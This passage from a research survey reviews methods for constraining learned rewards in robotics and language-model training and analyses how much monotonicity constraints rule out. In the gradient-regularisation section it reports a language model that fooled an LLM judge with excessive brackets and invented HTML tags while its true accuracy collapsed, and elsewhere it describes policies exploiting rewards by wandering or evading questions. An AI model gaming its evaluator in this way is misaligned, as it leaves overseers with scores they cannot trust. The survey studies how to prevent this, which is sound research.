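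Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in *Rank2Reward* when they learned progress from video. They took pairs of frames from one demonstration, marked the later frame as preferred and fitted a Bradley–Terry score u to these pairs, so they needed no human comparisons. If the starting frame scores 0, the model's probability that a state s is further along than the start is p(s) = σ(u(s)). The policy can then use log p(s) as its reward.

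They justify the ordering by assuming that the true reward is positive at every step, and infer that a state's value (the total reward still to come) rises along an optimal path. This does not follow in general. In an episode with three steps worth one point each, the value falls from 3 to 2 to 1. The value does rise if the robot loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal, going from −3 to −2 to −1. Many reaching tasks work this way, so the method can still work, but its success depends on the task as well as the demonstrator's skill.

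Yang and colleagues warn that a policy trained on the ranking alone will exploit it. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional maze with two walls and 20 demonstrated routes. The ranking gave high scores to areas that no demonstration had entered, and moving towards higher scores did not necessarily lead to the goal.

They therefore added a classifier, D(s), which estimates the probability that a state came from a demonstration and not from the policy. The full reward is

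log p(s) + α log(D(s) / (1 − D(s))).

When the policy enters an area without demonstrations, the classifier learns to recognise the new states, so D falls and lowers the reward. In the maze, this removed the spurious high scores as training went on.

The progress term also has an upper bound. Since p is 0.5 at the start and cannot exceed 1, even a badly wrong ranking adds at most log 2, or about 0.69, to a state's reward relative to the start. With α = 1 and D = 0.5 at the start, the classifier cancels this gain wherever D falls below one third. But the classifier penalises any departure from the demonstrations, so it would also lower the reward for a route better than the demonstrator's.

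Yang and colleagues used a real robot arm to compare the full reward with GAIL, an established method that uses only a classifier. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Task | Measure | Ranking and classifier | Classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance from goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing | Final distance from goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Pushing past an obstacle | Steps needed to learn | 4,391 | Failed |
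| Opening a drawer | Steps needed to learn | 6,079 | Failed |
| Sweeping | Objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | Steps needed to learn | 79 | Failed |

The ranking made the harder tasks learnable in under two hours of robot time, which is good evidence that it speeds up learning. The classifier, which has no monotonicity constraint, protected against high scores in unfamiliar places. Simulation results were more mixed. The method was clearly ahead on four of eight tasks, but a competing method that matches whole trajectories beat it at pushing and at opening a door.

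Yang and colleagues also trained the method on 20,000 video clips of people handling objects, using each clip's last frame as its goal. In four held-out clips, the reward generally rose when they supplied the right goal and did not rise consistently when they supplied a wrong one. The test was small and used mismatched goals instead of failed attempts at the right goal.

### Rewarding the passage of time

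A reward that rises steadily can also rise during a failed attempt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, measured this with a baseline that gives a reward of t/T at step t of an episode with T steps. This baseline meets the steady-progress constraint in every episode, including failed ones, where it gives the last step the maximum reward of 1.

Their benchmark has 2,454 episodes from five text environments, including simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. Half the episodes are successes. In the other half, an agent acts at random on the same tasks and earns a true reward of zero throughout. One task is to put a hot potato on the dining table. In the successful episode, the agent finds a potato, heats it in the microwave and takes it to the table. In the failed one, it wanders between cabinets and opens an empty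 drawer. Scoring by elapsed time alone gives both endings the same score.

Shen and colleagues measured error as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards. The error is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation.

| Source of the reward | Error |
|---|---|
| Critic trained on other data | 0.738 |
| Reward models trained on one environment | 0.476 to 0.597 |
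| Clock | 0.540 |
| Best language-model judge | 0.322 |
| Comparison of current state with goal | 0.297 |
| Reward model trained on all five environments | 0.282 |

The critic and two of the five single-environment models did worse than the clock. If a success and a failure of equal length are scored together, the clock's correlation with the true reward is roughly 1/√5, or 0.45, which gives an error of about 0.53. A reward that cannot distinguish success from failure can therefore have a moderate correlation just because it rises during successes. This makes correlations reported for other progress rewards hard to interpret unless they are compared with the clock's.

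The researchers' own method, StateFactory, doesn't assume that progress increases with time. A language model breaks each observation into objects and attributes, such as the potato's location and temperature, and does the same for the goal. The reward is the similarity between the descriptions of the current state and the goal, so it can fall if the agent undoes its work. An agent that used this reward to rank possible actions completed 56% of the household tasks, up from 34% without it.

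Even so, the benchmark cannot show how well the method handles setbacks. Its labels for the expert's steps in successful episodes are themselves t/T, so walking to the microwave counts for as much as heating the potato. Shen and colleagues also discarded any random episode that overlapped with an expert's. This kept accidental progress out of the failures, but it also excluded attempts that begin well and then go wrong, where it matters most that a progress reward falls. An agent that heats the potato and then drops it on the floor is one example.

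### Teaching one feature at a time

A person can also demonstrate how a single feature changes, separately from the task. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) considered a robot that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. Its owner pushes the arm aside, but none of the robot's existing features explains the push. The robot then asks for demonstrations called feature traces. The person places the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and guides it away until the distance feels safe, so the feature's value should fall throughout the movement.

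A network learns the feature φ from a Bradley–Terry loss over every pair of states in a trace, with the earlier state labeled as higher in value. A trace with 40 states gives 780 pairs. Other loss terms encourage all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The robot then adds the feature to its reward and uses the original push to set the feature's weight.

This is still a soft constraint along a path, but the paths suit the purpose better. People can move the arm away from the laptop in several directions and from several heights. They can also start in places that any good demonstration would avoid, so the robot learns about bad states directly.

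Bobu and colleagues checked the learned rewards far from the training data, on 10,000 states drawn from everywhere the arm could reach. Across three tasks, and at every amount of data they tried, rewards learned from feature traces were closer to the true reward than those from a reward network trained on demonstrations, in the tradition of Finn and colleagues. They then planned routes between 100 pairs of start and goal positions under each learned reward and scored them with the true reward. The routes based on traces scored better. The planning test is more informative about exploitation, because a planner tends to choose routes that the learned reward overrates. However, an average score does not show how often the cup still passed over the laptop.

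The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of monotonicity, because the two methods received different information. The traces covered states above the laptop, while the demonstrations were meant to be nearly optimal. Bobu and colleagues suggest that this difference may have helped the trace-based method, as may learning each feature separately from its weight. Measuring the effect of the ordering would require giving both methods the same states.

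Twelve people with technical backgrounds also taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were somewhat less accurate than the experts', though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Rewards built on these features were still more accurate than those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to rewards taught from scratch, one feature after another. The extended method usually outperformed learning from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features.

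The method works best for features that change gradually. When a feature has no monotone path from its highest value to its lowest, the person must also estimate how strong the feature is at each end of the trace. Bobu and colleagues expect people to find discontinuous features, such as hard limits, cumbersome to teach. Many ruled-out outcomes are discontinuous. For example, a flag for whether someone was hurt jumps from 0 to 1, so nobody can guide a robot smoothly between the two values.

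The network can also learn the wrong feature from correctly ordered traces. For example, if the arm always tilts as it moves away from the laptop, tilt explains the ordering as well as distance does. When the researchers trained the network on positions and orientations together, accidental correlations between them made learning difficult, so they reported results for one or the other.

### A sign restriction that changed behaviour

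The clearest evidence that a constraint stopped an unwanted behaviour from being rewarded comes from a much simpler setting. In *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2022) used an eight-by-eight grid where an agent must go from the top left corner to a goal in the bottom right. A simulated teacher compared pairs of short trajectories and always preferred the one that stayed closer to the goal on average. The true reward was zero at the goal and negative everywhere else.

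Most of the experiments used eight-step trajectories, and comparisons of equal-length trajectories cannot determine whether the rewards are positive or negative. After 40 comparisons, an established method called PEBBLE had learned rewards that correctly decreased with distance from the goal but were positive in every cell.

An agent that earns a positive reward for every move can score more by not finishing. Suppose each move earns 0.5 points and an episode ends at the goal or after 100 moves. An agent that wanders for all 100 moves collects 50 points, while one that takes the shortest route of 14 moves collects 7. If each move costs 0.5 points instead, the shortest route scores higher, at −7 compared with −50 for wandering.

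Verma and Metcalf's method, PRIOR, addresses this with soft constraints that encourage the rewards along a trajectory to match two estimates of how much each state matters. One estimate comes from a network that predicts the trajectory's final state from the earlier ones, and the other from a network that predicts the teacher's choice. With 40 comparisons, PRIOR learned negative rewards and a policy that reached the goal, while PEBBLE needed at least 96. Neither method succeeded with trajectories of three or five steps.

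They then tried a hard constraint. They passed the network's output x through

r = (tanh(x) − 1) / 2,

which always lies between −1 and 0. Under this restriction, PEBBLE and PRIOR both learned the optimal policy. PRIOR's rewards still resembled the true ones more closely, with a distance of 0.54 compared with 0.82 for PEBBLE, but this made no difference to whether the agent found the best route. One line of code had corrected the behaviour that the more elaborate soft constraints were partly there to fix.

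This comparison isolates the constraint better than the robot experiments do, since only the range of PEBBLE's output differed. But it used a small grid and a teacher who never made mistakes. The restriction also suits this task, in which an agent can stop losing points early only by reaching the goal. If the grid had a pit three moves from the start that ended the episode, two ordinary moves at −0.5 each and a fall at −1, the lowest reward the restriction allows, would total −2. The shortest route to the goal would total −7, so the agent would do better by jumping into the pit. To make the pit worse than the goal, the designers would have to score the fall below −6, which the restriction forbids.

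## Do constraints reduce reward hacking in language models?

A reward model for text has few named, measured inputs that designers can constrain. Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 instead limited the parts that make up the reward, the gap between two scores, the policy's gradient, or the way several rewards combine. All four report better language models, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the constraints.

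### A reward built from non-negative parts

In an ordinary reward model for text, a language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, and a final layer adds them up with weights. Both the numbers and the weights can be negative. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace this final layer with

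r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K, where every θₖ ≥ 0 and every Φₖ ≥ 0.

Each k is a factor, a property that the model learns on its own during training. θₖ measures how strongly a response shows the factor, and Φₖ is the factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. The implementation has 1,024 factors.

They want the factors to be sparse, so that only a few are active in any response and only a few carry much weight. A factor with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the reward for any response. They hope training will give such weights to properties like length, which often accompany quality without causing it.

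The model is Bayesian, so it represents each θₖ and Φₖ by a probability distribution instead of a single number. Each starts from a prior distribution whose density is highest at zero. Training minimises

average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) + η × (divergence of θ and Φ from their priors),

where η is 10⁻⁵. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The network that estimates θ and Φ also passes their scale through a ReLU, which can set a factor to exactly zero.

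The prior knowledge here is only a general belief that preferences depend on a few properties, each of which adds to the reward. Nobody specifies which properties these are, so the sign restriction contains no information about any particular outcome.

InfoRM is an earlier method that restricts how much information about a response can reach the score. With 40,000 training comparisons and Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, each reward model correctly ranked the following percentage of test comparisons:

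| Test set | Ordinary model | InfoRM | Non-negative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 68.8 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 71.4 | 75.2 |
| RewardBench | 64.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

The gains were smaller with a better base model and more data. With Gemma 2 and 400,000 comparisons, the ordinary model scored 77.5 on RewardBench, InfoRM scored 80.7 and the non-negative model scored 79.5.

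Accuracy on a fixed test set can miss the errors a policy would exploit, so Duan and colleagues also tested overoptimisation, the pattern Gao and colleagues measured in 2022. They generated up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and had a larger gold reward model score the selected responses. With Gemma 2, the ordinary reward model's own scores rose the most as the number of responses grew, but the gold model scored its selections lowest and the non-negative model's selections highest. This is the study's most relevant result, although the gold model was trained on the same collection of comparisons as the other reward models and may share errors that come from the data.

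They then used a non-negative reward model to train two Llama models with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The paper reports that average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 75.0% for one model and from 55.7% to 62.3% for the other. But the models' individual scores before this training average 67.5% and 62.1%, so the actual gains are 7.5 points and 0.2 points. About two thirds of the larger gain comes from a single trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%. The benchmarks test knowledge, reading, reasoning and coding, and a policy could do well on them while exploiting its reward model on other tasks.

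Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers, each with one answer from one of the trained models and one from the same model before training. On average they preferred the trained model in 51% of pairs and the original in 31%, with ties in the rest. Training clearly did not ruin the model, but this result can't be credited to the constraint because the experts did not compare the trained model with one trained on an ordinary reward model.

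### Non-negativity or sparsity?

Requiring scores to be non-negative does not rule out any ranking of a finite set of responses, because adding a large enough constant makes every score non-negative without changing the fit. One factor is enough to represent the shifted scores, with Φ₁ = 1 and θ₁ equal to the shifted score. A non-negative model can therefore rank a response that discloses a stranger's address above every other response in the set. Duan and colleagues argue that their design does not fundamentally limit what the model can express, because it does not restrict how the language model computes the factors.

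The restriction does make it awkward to penalize a response, because no factor can lower the score and the model has to represent a bad property through the absence of good ones. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret some of the factors with the largest weights. It described factor 343 as a sign of mishandled safety and poor answers, including needless refusals. The response that activated this factor most strongly refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The factor had an activation of 0.97 and a weight of 0.0302, so it added about 0.03 to that response's reward. GPT-5's interpretation is uncertain, since elsewhere the paper groups the same factor with safety refusals and polite suggestions of alternatives, which may deserve credit when a request is dangerous.

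Sparsity is a more plausible explanation for the results, because it limits how many accidental patterns the reward can combine, though it still permits a reward that depends on one bad pattern. Duan and colleagues did not test a sparse model with signed factors, or a non-negative model without sparsity, so we cannot separate the effects of sparsity and non-negativity from their results. Reducing η tenfold, which weakens the pull towards the priors, left RewardBench accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7%. The priors therefore seem to matter little for that result, though the ReLU could still be making the factors sparse.

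The learning rates also differed. In the Gemma experiments, Duan and colleagues trained the non-negative model at five times the baselines' rate, and they used ten times the baseline rate when refining an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. In one Gemma experiment, the non-negative model reached 71.75% accuracy within a quarter of a pass through the data, while the baselines had difficulty reaching that level after one and a half passes. The higher learning rate might explain part of that difference. Training the ordinary model at the same rate would be an easy way to check.

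### Does the reward still depend on length and style?

Duan and colleagues measured the correlation between length and score, which is a weaker test than checking directly for invariance to length. They used the hard part of the RM-Bench test set, where the worse response to each prompt is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation was 0.488 for the ordinary model and 0.123 for the non-negative one, although nobody had specified that it should ignore length.

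Accuracy on the same comparisons rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, below the 50% expected from choosing at random. The non-negative model still preferred the worse response in nearly two thirds of the comparisons, even though the correlation had fallen by three quarters.

These results are compatible because the correlation pools responses to different prompts, whereas accuracy compares two responses to the same prompt. On RM-Bench's safety questions, the non-negative model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 86.5%. If many of the correct answers there are short refusals, scoring them higher would weaken the overall correlation between length and reward, but the model could still favour the longer of two answers to an ordinary question.

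Formatting also seems to have kept its influence. GPT-5 described factor 491 as capturing step-by-step instructional writing, with numbered steps and subheadings, more than factual depth or correctness. The factor's weight was 0.0289, among the twenty largest and close to that of factor 343.

Designers who want to remove a particular bias can target it directly. Duan and colleagues mention ODIN, a 2024 method aimed mainly at response length, and argue that such corrections generalise poorly to other biases. This is a drawback when designers don't know which biases a reward model has, but it matters less for length, which they already know about and can measure.

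For example, they could collect pairs of responses with the same content but different lengths and add each pair to the training data twice, with the longer response winning once and losing once. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the combined loss is

−log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ),

which is lowest when Δ = 0. This encourages invariance on those pairs. Measuring Δ on fresh pairs would then test it more directly than a correlation can.

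### Similar responses, similar scores

Another piece of prior knowledge is that two nearly identical responses should usually receive nearly the same reward. The Bradley–Terry loss works against this, because it keeps widening the gap between winner and loser after their order is correct. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, added a second term that pushes back:

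−log σ(Δ) − log σ(M − Δ),

where Δ is the winner's lead and M is a cap on it. The two terms balance at Δ = M/2, so training widens smaller leads and narrows larger ones. The constraint is soft, and a lead can exceed M.

The cap depends on how similar the responses are:

M = β₁ / (similarity + β₂) + β₃.

One version measures the similarity of two responses by dividing the length of the shorter by the length of the longer. Another uses the angle between numerical representations of the two texts. In the length version, Zhou and colleagues set β₂ to 0.001 and β₃ to −5. If β₁ were 10, two responses of equal length would have a cap of about 5 and a target lead of 2.5. If one were twice as long as the other, the cap would be about 15 and the target 7.5.

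Zhou and colleagues tested the method on summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions with preference data. Their reward models ranked responses slightly more accurately than ordinary reward models did, while random or fixed caps made the models slightly less accurate, so the similarity measure contributed to the improvement. In the dialogue task, GPT-4 judged the resulting policies, and their win rate was 2.48% higher than with standard training. When they added the cap to direct preference optimisation, the win rate rose by 2.95%. These gains are small, and a win rate does not measure whether the policy had stopped exploiting any particular error.

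The cap can work against ruling out a bad outcome. If a stranger's home address is added to a copy of an ordinary answer, the two texts are almost identical, so the method assigns them one of its smallest target leads, although designers would want a large one. The length version also allows the biggest leads between responses of very different lengths, so if annotators tend to choose longer answers, the reward could come to depend on length even more.

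### Sharp differences as a sign of error

Ackermann and colleagues start from a similar belief, but they use it to guide the policy. They assume the intended reward is Lipschitz, so it differs by at most Lδ between two responses that are at most δ apart. If the proxy scores of two such responses differ by more than K, where K > Lδ, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them.

They turn this into a lower bound on the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss. Let P be the probability that two responses sampled from the policy are within δ of each other but differ by more than K in proxy reward. Then

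loss of proxy − loss of intended reward ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P.

For example, suppose Lδ = 0.5 and K = 3. Under the intended reward, the probability of preferring either response is between 38% and 62%. Under the proxy, it is above 95% or below 5%, so the proxy's probability is wrong by at least 33 percentage points. By a standard inequality, an error of this size in a yes-or-no probability adds at least 2 × 0.33², or 0.22, to the expected loss. If one pair in ten is like this, the average loss is at least 0.022 higher than with the intended reward.

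The bound shows that a proxy with sharp differences has errors, but a proxy without them may also be inaccurate. When P is zero, the bound is also zero, and the proxy's loss could still be anything.

Ackermann and colleagues then try to keep the policy away from sharp peaks. Let J(φ) be the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters φ. Training maximises

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where ∇J(φ) lists the slopes of the average reward in each of the policy's parameters. The penalty, called gradient regularisation, favours policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. To estimate its effect, they compute the gradient, move the parameters a tiny distance along it and compute the gradient again.

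This penalty acts on slopes with respect to the policy's parameters, whereas a Lipschitz constraint on the reward model acts on slopes with respect to that model's inputs. The penalty doesn't change the reward model, so if the model gives a high score to an answer that discloses an address, it still will after training. The penalty can only make the policy less likely to produce that answer.

The mathematical link between flat regions of parameters and flat regions of responses also requires assumptions that language models do not meet. Ackermann and colleagues prove it for a policy that adds Gaussian noise to a continuous action, but a language model chooses discrete tokens. The theory requires a measure of distance between texts, and they suggest basing it on the model's internal representations, which might place responses with similar meanings close together. They rely on experiments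 to show that the method works for text.

The experiments are encouraging. They compared gradient regularisation with no regularisation and with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, using Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes. The AlpacaFarm numbers are win rates against reference answers, and the GSM8K numbers are percentages of school mathematics problems answered correctly.

| Task and source of reward | Model size | No penalty | Usual penalty | Gradient penalty |
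|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, learned reward | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, rule-based reward | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The results with a language-model judge are the best evidence on reward hacking in the four studies, because a program could check whether the model's answers were correct. The 1.5B model solved 37.5% of the problems before training and 1.9% after training without a penalty. In the experiment with the 0.5B model, the judge's scores climbed sharply while true accuracy fell, and Ackermann and colleagues saw the model using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags to fool the judge. The length of the policy's gradient increased as this began. Gradient regularisation prevented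 the collapse and gave higher accuracy than the usual penalty.

The AlpacaFarm results are weaker evidence, because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the final answers. But a separate experiment on summaries, with a larger reward model as the gold standard, supports the proposed mechanism. Under strong gradient regularisation, the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own responses fell below its starting value, so the policy had moved towards responses on which the proxy was more accurate.

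Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could also favour regions where the reward is flat but wrong. It might then cause reward hacking, and the gradient would mislead anyone monitoring it for problems. They did not observe this in their experiments, but it is easy to imagine a reward model that adds three points to any answer that praises the user's question, however the praise is worded. Small changes in wording would not change the score, so the gradient would not reveal the error.

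The Lipschitz assumption can also fail for the outcomes designers most want to exclude. Adding one line with a stranger's address to an answer should lower the reward abruptly. A distance based on meaning might place the original and altered answers far apart, but someone would have to check this. Ackermann and colleagues raise a similar concern about mathematics, where the true reward might be positive for one correct answer and zero for everything close to it.

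### Making harm harder to offset

Language models often learn from several rewards at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If these rewards are added together, a very helpful answer can offset serious harm. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the Inada conditions from economics, which describe a good whose first units are extremely valuable and whose later units add less and less.

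Their transformation applies to one reward r and has a threshold τ:

- Above the threshold, the new reward is U(r − τ + 1), where U(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln C when γ = 1.
- At or below it, the new reward is β(r − τ).

A larger γ makes the upper part flatten sooner, and a larger β makes the lower part steeper. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and chose β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0 by trying a small set of values. With these values, a positive harmlessness score h becomes ln(1 + h), and a negative one becomes 2h. The threshold τ is meaningful only relative to the reward's zero point, which comparisons alone do not fix.

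Suppose one answer scores 7 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while another scores 2.5 and 1. Simple addition gives 4 and 3.5, so the harmful answer wins. After the transformation, the totals are 1 and about 3.2, and the safer answer wins. But if the harmful answer scored 10 for helpfulness, its total would be 4 and it would win again. The Inada conditions require an infinite slope at the lower end, but here each further point of harm cancels two points of helpfulness instead of one, so enough helpfulness can still outweigh any harm.

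Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with and without the transformation and used a larger Gemma model as a judge to compare the results. They also switched off one part of the transformation at a time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the transformed version to simple addition, counting each tie as half.

| Below the threshold | Above the threshold | More harmless | More helpful |
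|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of 2 | Logarithm | 61% | 52% |
| Slope of 1 | Logarithm | 57% | 27% |
| Slope of 2 | Straight line | 57% | 59% |

The full transformation made answers less harmful without making them less helpful. Removing the logarithm lowered harmlessness by 4 points and raised helpfulness by 7, so the smooth flattening contributed little. Most of the benefit seems to come from the steeper slope for harmful answers. With the logarithm alone, the model became much less helpful because it evaded questions.

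This evasion is surprising, since diminishing returns ought to discourage a policy from collecting more and more harmlessness reward. The policy trained with simple addition already had a related problem. When asked for ideas about what makes up a culture, it added a smiley face and repeated disclaimers that it was not a doctor, while the transformed version gave an ordinary answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues present several such examples but do not count how often the disclaimers appeared, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

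### Optimising towards a known bad outcome

None of the four studies named in advance an outcome that should never receive a high reward, constrained the reward model to give it a low one, and then optimised a policy hard enough to test for exceptions. Ackermann and colleagues noticed the brackets and HTML tags after training had gone wrong, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues found the disclaimers by reading answers. Win rates and benchmark averages can improve even as a rare bad outcome becomes more common.

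These researchers could run such a test with the methods they already use. For example, they could train two reward models on the same comparisons at the same learning rate, and constrain one of them using a rating of whether a response discloses a stranger's address. They would then train a policy on each reward model and have people count the disclosures. The reward models and the scorer that produces the rating should not do the counting, because a policy might have learned to exploit their errors.

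The strength of the optimisation would matter a great deal. Suppose one response in 1,000 from the starting policy discloses an address, and the reward model wrongly ranks every such response first. If engineers select the best of 405 responses, the chance that the selected response discloses an address is 1 − 0.999^405, or about 33%. Over 1,000 prompts, disclosures would rise from about 1 to about 330, and the fault would be obvious. If only one response in a million discloses an address, the same selection would produce a disclosure for about 0.04% of prompts, and a test of 1,000 prompts would probably find none. Reinforcement learning can make a rare response common over many updates, so a reward model that passes the selection test could still fail once a policy trains on it.

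## Which outcomes does a satisfied constraint rule out?

Suppose a warehouse robot's reward model satisfies monotonicity for every input, so the reward never falls as deliveries d increase and never rises as breakages b increase. Many rewards meet this condition, and the designers cannot know in advance which one training will produce. They can rule out an outcome as the policy's target only if it is not the best outcome under any of those rewards. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) calls an alternative possibly strictly optimal if it is best under some preference model that fits everything known, tied at most with alternatives equivalent to it.

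### Monotonicity rules out dominated outcomes

The definition of monotonicity implies the following result when designers constrain every feature and no two available outcomes have identical features. Some monotone reward makes an outcome x the unique best exactly when no available alternative dominates x.

If an alternative y dominates x, it equals or beats x on every feature. Every monotone reward then gives r(y) ≥ r(x), so x cannot be the unique best outcome.

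Now suppose nothing dominates x. Define

r(z) = 1 if z is at least as good as x on every feature, and 0 otherwise.

Improving a feature of z can change its reward from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so r is monotone. The outcome x has reward 1. Any other available outcome with reward 1 would equal or beat x on every feature, and because its features are not identical to x's, it would dominate x. No available outcome dominates x, so x is the only available outcome with reward 1.

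For example, suppose the robot can work one of three shifts: a careful one that delivers ten parcels and breaks nothing, a second that delivers ten and breaks eight items, or a much faster one that delivers thirty and breaks eight. The careful shift dominates the second but not the fast one, which has more deliveries. Monotonicity therefore rules out damage that gains nothing, but a shift that causes damage can still rank highest if it makes more deliveries.

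A dominated outcome can also tie for first place, as it does under a reward that ignores breakage. Requiring every breakage to lower the reward by at least one point removes such ties. It does not rule out the fast shift, because the designers' rule would still permit r = 1,000 × (the 0-or-1 reward above) + d − b.

The jump from 0 to 1 may look artificial, and a Lipschitz constraint would forbid it. But a gentler reward works just as well. For the fast shift, take

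r(d, b) = min(0, d − 30, 8 − b).

The fast shift scores 0 and the careful one scores −20. Any shift with fewer than thirty deliveries or more than eight breakages scores below zero. The reward r changes by at most 1 for each extra parcel or broken item, and multiplying r by a small positive number would satisfy a tighter limit. r is also concave because it is a minimum of linear functions, so extra parcels bring diminishing returns. Without any data, then, a Lipschitz limit and joint concavity rule out no more winners than monotonicity does.

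Requiring a linear reward rules out more. If the robot can stay idle (0, 0) or deliver ten parcels and break eight items (10, 8), then a shift with four deliveries and four breakages (4, 4) can never be the unique best. The other two average five deliveries and four breakages, so at least one of them always scores at least as high as that shift.

The result weakens if some features have no constraint. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a used car, whose price should never rise with mileage. A model that obeys this rule could still price a red car with high mileage above a blue one with low mileage. An alternative then rules out x only if it matches x exactly on every unconstrained feature.

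### How many outcomes remain possible

Dominance becomes rare as designers add features, because the alternative has to hold its own on all of them. Draw n outcomes at random, with independent features that vary continuously. Let M_k(n) be the expected number of undominated outcomes when there are k features. With one feature, only the best outcome is undominated, so M₁(n) = 1. For more features,

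M_k(n) = M_{k−1}(1)/1 + M_{k−1}(2)/2 + … + M_{k−1}(n)/n.

The recursion follows from sorting the outcomes from best to worst on the last feature. Only the u − 1 outcomes ahead of the u-th one can dominate it. It is undominated if none of them beats it on all the remaining k − 1 features, which has probability M_{k−1}(u)/u. *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives the recursion as a known result for the probability that one given outcome is undominated. Multiplying that probability by n gives the version here.

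With two features and 1,000 outcomes, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. Continuing the recursion gives:

| Constrained features | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undominated outcomes out of 1,000 | 7 | 29 | 76 | 157 | 270 | 537 | 765 |

The usual approximation for large n, (ln n)^(k−1)/(k−1)!, is noticeably too low here. It gives 24 for three features and 55 for four.

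Among 1,000 random outcomes, monotonicity rules out more than 99% as unique winners when there are two features, less than a quarter when there are ten, and almost none when there are about twenty. One random outcome beats another on all k features with probability 1/2^k, so 1,000 outcomes contain on average 1,000 × 999/2^k pairs in which one dominates the other. For k = 20 that is about one pair. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) proves that the threshold above which such pairs become unlikely is roughly 2.885 × ln n features for n outcomes. The paper counts outcomes that dominate no other, which is equivalent to counting undominated outcomes with the direction of every feature reversed. Because the threshold grows with the logarithm of n, having a million outcomes would raise it only from about 20 features to about 40.

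Independence is a strong assumption, and the result is even weaker when features trade off against each other, as when a robot breaks more because it drives faster. If 1,000 outcomes are spread evenly over a triangle, so that a high value of one feature leaves little room for the other, the expected number of undominated outcomes is about √(1,000π) − 1, or 55, compared with 7 for two independent features. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) studies the same arrangement with d features and counts records, meaning outcomes that nothing earlier in the sequence dominates. Among n outcomes, the number of records grows like n^(1−1/d), much faster than any power of ln n.

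Coarse features have the opposite effect. Replacing measurements with yes-or-no features lets monotonicity rule out more outcomes, but loses detail. Jacobovic and Zuk also give exact formulas for these features. If each of ten features is equally likely to be good or bad, about 7 of 1,000 outcomes are undominated, and only about 3 of those have features that no other outcome shares.

Comparing random outcomes is also a harsh test, since designers often have a particular alternative in mind. If an answer discloses a stranger's home address, the policy could usually give the same answer without the address. This redacted answer dominates the original if it rates at least as well on everything else, but small errors in the ratings can prevent that. Suppose nine other ratings should be equal for the two answers, but each contains a little independent random noise. The redacted answer then rates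 at least as well as the original on all nine with probability 1/2⁹, or about 0.2%.

### Choosing between uncertain outcomes

A policy usually produces different outcomes with different probabilities, and training raises its expected reward. The matching condition for policies is first-order stochastic dominance. With a single beneficial feature, policy P dominates policy Q if P is at least as likely as Q to exceed each level of that feature, and more likely to exceed at least one. *Loss Aversion and State-Dependent Linear Utility Functions for Monetary Returns* (2024) proves that one lottery over ordered sums of money dominates another exactly when every increasing utility function in the paper's class gives the first lottery a higher expected value. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) explains that investors can shorten a list of assets by discarding the dominated ones before considering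 attitudes to risk.

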